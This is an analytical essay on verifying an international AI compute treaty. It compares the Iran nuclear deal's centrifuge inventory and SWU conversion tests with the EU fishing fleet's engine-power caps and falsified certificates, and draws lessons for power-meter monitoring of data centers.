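The nuclear deal could limit Iran's enrichment capacity by counting centrifuges because it also restricted which model Iran could use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Iran had about 1,000 IR-2ms installed at Natanz before the deal. In working cascades, they could have produced about 3,700 SWU a year, almost as much as the 4,000 from all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Under a limit of 5,060 centrifuges of any kind, those IR-2ms would have used only about a fifth of Iran's allowance.

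The count was also easy to relate to the deal's purpose, which was to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. In a year, 5,060 IR-1s could enrich natural uranium to produce about 21 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, probably a little less than a simple weapon needs. The deal also limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, because starting with partly enriched uranium would have shortened that time.

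Inspectors had to know each machine's model and whether it was in a cascade or in storage, but not how well it ran, so the deal did without a conversion factor. It still relied on an inventory that went down to components. Iran agreed with the E3/EU+3 to declare every rotor tube and bellows, the spinning cylinders of a centrifuge and the flexible joints between them. Inspectors could count and number these parts for 20 years and watch the equipment that made them.

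### A conversion factor for later years

The negotiators knew that the single-model rule would not last, because Iran planned to install IR-2ms and IR-4s from the eleventh year. The parties therefore needed a way to compare these models with IR-1s. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published the method in *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016).

The procedure fixed the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year, slightly above its usual output. For each of the other two models, inspectors would choose one cascade at random. Iran would run it at a steady flow for nine hours, then collect all the enriched uranium and waste from the next three. Iran and the IAEA would both weigh the containers, and each would analyze half the samples. Dividing the result by the number of centrifuges and scaling it up to a year would give the output per machine. They would do this twice on the same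 cascade and take the average, then repeat the exercise every eight months.

Iran had a reason to make its machines look weak, because the test result would determine how many more cascades it could install. Inspectors could therefore check that every centrifuge was running at its normal speed and that the cascade was arranged as in production. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could similarly run a standard program on a rack they choose at random and apply the measured performance per watt to every rack of that model. One test per rack model would be enough, but inspectors would still need to know each model's share of the power.

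Iran stopped implementing the deal years before these tests were due, so nobody found out whether they would have worked.

### What inspectors could confirm

While the deal ran, inspectors kept an exact count of Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) reported no more than 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz. Iran had taken 52 machines out of storage in the latest quarter to replace failed ones. At Fordow, inspectors found 1,020 centrifuges in six cascades, 10 in a research setup, one on its own and 13 in storage, for a total of 1,044. They could visit the enrichment buildings at both plants daily on request.

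Iran had installed 33 IR-6 centrifuges and tested up to 10 of them with uranium, but the deal did not allow tests with 30 until the middle of its ninth year. Iran and the IAEA were still discussing this, the inspectors' one open question, in May 2019. The inspectors knew how many machines there were, so the dispute seems to have been about what the deal allowed. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the parties should have enforced this part of the deal more strictly, because moving from single machines to small cascades is a critical step in developing a new model.

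The IAEA estimated the extra cost of its work at €9.2 million a year, or about €1,500 for each of the 6,104 centrifuges, although the money also paid for inspections of uranium stocks and other facilities. At the same rate, monitoring the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about €30 billion a year, so a treaty on AI would have to rely on checking samples of them.

### How the deal ended

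The deal broke down because of politics, not because inspections failed. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, when Iran was still complying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Iran began to drop its commitments in May 2019 and stopped implementing them altogether in February 2021. In June 2022, it ordered the removal of the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA used to monitor the deal.

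The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency can no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made or has. Until Israel and the United States attacked Iran's declared plants in June 2025, inspectors could still count the machines there, but they could not find out how many others Iran had built. Almost all inspections have stopped since a second round of attacks began in February 2026.

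Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

An inventory is fragile because it depends on an unbroken record of what a country has made, moved and destroyed. A power meter is less vulnerable to gaps in that record. Inspectors who regained access after four years could read a data center's current load without knowing its history, though they would still have to resample the racks to update the conversion factor and search for undeclared sites.

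Iran's declared plants in May 2025 also show how misleading a machine count is when models differ. Iran Watch lists about 21,900 installed machines of the four main models, 4.3 times the number the deal allowed for enrichment. Based on each model's output in working cascades, their capacity was about 63,000 SWU a year, almost 16 times the capacity of the permitted IR-1s. The remaining IR-1s made up a third of the machines but only 9 percent of the capacity.

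Iran could expand this quickly partly because the newer models fit the existing cascade pipes, much as an operator can put new servers into a hall that already has power and cooling. Iran also installed seven additional types of centrifuge from November 2019, and the Institute for Science and International Security concludes that centrifuge development probably continued while the deal was in force.

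Storage also made the limits easy to reverse. The same institute estimated in 2021 that if Iran returned to the deal but stored its advanced machines instead of destroying them, it could produce enough material for a weapon in five to six months rather than twelve. Sealed AI chips would carry the same risk, as would the unplugged chips that a power cap ignores. A government that left the agreement could switch them on as soon as it had the electricity.

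### A freeze on chip models

The AI equivalent would be a treaty that let each country run only one named type of system and keep everything else switched off. A single known factor would then convert power to computing capacity, so a power meter reading would be enough to calculate capacity. At a site known to have only CloudMatrix systems, 100 megawatts corresponds to about 54 exaFLOP/s.

Inspections would also be simpler. If the treaty permits only CloudMatrix, any Nvidia rack in use is a violation, and inspectors can recognize it without a list of racks. They could choose racks from a floor plan, using the same sample sizes as in other spot checks. In this respect, a power cap with a model freeze would need less information than Iran's deal did.

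It would be very hard to agree on a server model, however. If both countries had to use H100 servers, American companies would have to turn off their Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks. They would then need 1.7 to 2.1 times the electricity to do as much computing as a Vera Rubin site. China could not comply without a large supply of H100s, which American export controls are meant to keep it from getting.

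Each country could instead keep a different model, such as the GB200 NVL72 in the United States and CloudMatrix in China, with China allowed 231 megawatts for every 100 in the United States. But ChinaTalk estimates that the Ascend 910C, the chip in CloudMatrix, provides only about 27 percent of the computing inside China. The government would have to switch off the rest, including chips from nine other Chinese makers and everything it has bought from Nvidia. Replacing failed chips could also be difficult, because many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan.

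Even with a generous electricity allowance, China would be left with 2025 hardware for as long as the freeze lasted, and Huawei could not use any better hardware it developed. This is close to the permanent second place that Salib expects Beijing to reject. The United States would also object, because its advantage lies in new chips and Nvidia's business depends on selling them.

Iran accepted a freeze under quite different conditions. It was the only party whose centrifuges the deal limited, and in return it got relief from sanctions on its oil, banks and trade. The permitted model was the one Iran already used most. The freeze was also temporary, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) noted that Iran intended to expand its program rapidly as the limits expired.

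A milder rule from the deal might suit AI better. Iran could build or test only the centrifuge models named in the text, and the parties were to agree on a template describing each one. A treaty on AI could let operators install any listed system but require a measured conversion factor before a new one went on the list, so each new generation of chips would have a settled factor before it was installed. Companies would dislike the delay, and a country might use the approval process to hold back its rival's best product. Sites would also still have mixed hardware, so inspectors would still need to know each model's share of the power.

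Some of what made Iran's limits verifiable has no counterpart in computing. Inspectors could weigh and analyze the enriched uranium and compare it with the uranium a plant took in, but a data center's calculations leave no comparable product. The scale also differs, since Iran was permitted 5,060 centrifuges in one plant, while a single 100-megawatt CloudMatrix site has 69,000 chips.

Electricity use is much more helpful for finding data centers than for finding centrifuges. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, says that centrifuges need 95 percent less energy than gaseous diffusion, the older method, for the same amount of enrichment. A hidden enrichment plant can therefore use little power, and it can also take up little space. The Iran Primer reports that IR-6 centrifuges in a building twice the size of a hockey rink could produce enough material for a weapon in two and a half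 months, starting from natural uranium. More efficient chips make hidden data centers smaller too, but a site large enough to matter under a national power cap still draws megawatts.

### Engine power in Europe's fishing fleet

Europe's fishing rules are closer to a plain power cap. Each EU country has a ceiling on its fleet's total engine power and another on its total tonnage. Some fisheries also limit effort, which is engine power multiplied by time at sea. A boat with a 400-kilowatt engine that spends 100 days at sea uses 40,000 kilowatt-days.

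Governments chose engine power because they can't easily measure how much fish a boat can catch. The link between power and catching ability is strongest for trawlers, which need power to drag their nets. However, the national ceiling has no conversion factor, so every kilowatt counts the same, whatever nets or fish-finding equipment the boat has.

Limits on individual boats can partly reflect how the boats fish. Since 2022, the maximum in the Spanish Mediterranean has been 904 horsepower (about 665 kilowatts) for trawlers and 455 horsepower (about 335 kilowatts) for purse seiners, which surround a school of fish with a net, according to the conservation group Oceana (2025). An inspector on the dock can tell the two kinds of boat apart, so checking which limit applies takes almost no effort.

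Kilowatts were much harder to check. Officials do not normally monitor an engine's power while a boat is fishing, so they rely on a certificate that states its maximum. Member states are responsible for certifying and verifying this figure, according to the European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power*. An owner whose certificate understates the engine's power can fish with a bigger engine while using up less of the fleet's allowance.

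### False certificates

For a European Commission study of whether the certificates were reliable, inspectors measured engine power aboard 68 vessels in 14 countries. Agence Europe's *an external commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels* reported that the engine was more powerful than its certificate stated in 51 percent of the checks, and that 16 percent of the vessels showed indirect signs of a problem. The Irish Examiner's *EU states failing to monitor fishery engine power* reported that the study called misreporting a "widespread phenomenon".

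The sample was so small that, even if the inspectors had chosen the vessels at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 39 to 63 percent. Ireland's fisheries authority told Afloat, an Irish boating magazine, that specialists appointed by the EU had selected the vessels, so they may not represent the whole fleet. The 51 percent figure also doesn't distinguish a boat slightly over its certified power from one with twice as much.

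Later evidence from Spain suggests that some of the differences between certified and actual engine power are large. Oceana studied 50 vessels in the Spanish Mediterranean and concluded that 94 percent appeared to have more power than certified. A fifth of them exceeded the legal maximum. It also found altered data sheets and tampering with the limiters meant to hold an engine below its full power. Oceana was looking for fraud in two types of fleet that need powerful engines, so 94 percent is not an estimate for all of Europe. But a fisherman also told the Green European Journal that his family's previous boat had more than 1,000 horsepower and a license for 500.

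These frauds would have been easy to discover. If half of all certificates are false, checking five boats at random gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. But governments did little checking. Agence Europe reports that the study judged the national verification systems ineffective and that some countries had none. Each government policed its own fishing industry, and strict enforcement would have put its boats at a disadvantage against those of more lenient neighbors.

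Many countries would be in the same position under a power cap if they verified their own data centers. A declared chip mix is like an engine certificate in that the operator gains by making the equipment look weaker than it is. The fishing record is a reason not to accept such declarations without inspections by someone who has an interest in finding errors, as each side had under New START.

### Meters on the boats

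The EU has responded by requiring certain categories of high-risk vessels to monitor their engine power continuously on board from January 10, 2028, according to EU Reporter. The requirement comes from the revised fisheries control regulation, which is legally binding, unlike the European Commission's *Technical specifications and guidance for the implementation of devices* (2025).

The devices measure the shaft that carries power to the propeller:

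power = 2π × turns per second × torque

Torque is the twisting force on the shaft. A shaft that turns five times a second with a torque of 15.9 kilonewton-meters carries about 500 kilowatts. *New EU engine power monitoring requirements*, published by VAF, which makes power monitors, says the monitors must be accurate to within 2.5 percent, resist tampering and store their data on board. At 500 kilowatts, the permitted error is 12.5 kilowatts, far too small to hide an engine with twice its certified power.

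With these devices, inspectors will need to know less about the engine. To check a certificate, they have to identify the engine model, find its maximum power and make sure that nobody has altered the limiter. A shaft meter records the power the engine delivers, regardless of the figure on its data sheet. It does not show what the engine could deliver at full throttle, just as a data center's meter does not show installed capacity.

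Most data centers' power use is easier to verify than a fishing boat's because they buy electricity from a utility that already measures and bills for it. A boat makes its own power from diesel, so no outsider has a reading to compare with the engine's certificate. False engine certificates are therefore weak evidence that operators could falsify a grid meter. They are more relevant to sites with their own gas turbines, such as the planned Stargate campus in New Mexico, and to any treaty that accepts the rated power of equipment instead of measuring the power it uses.

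Even if engine power were measured accurately, the European limit on it would not accurately limit fishing. The European Commission's *Commission launches new study on fishing fleet capacity and sustainability* reports that the fleet's engine power has fallen but that its capacity is still out of balance with the available fish. Better nets and sonar may be part of the reason, since they let a boat catch more with the same engine, although fish stocks can also shrink for other reasons.

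The EU can keep using a fixed unit partly because fishing boats improve slowly. Chips improve so quickly that a cap in unadjusted megawatts would soon be out of date, even if every site's power use were measured perfectly.
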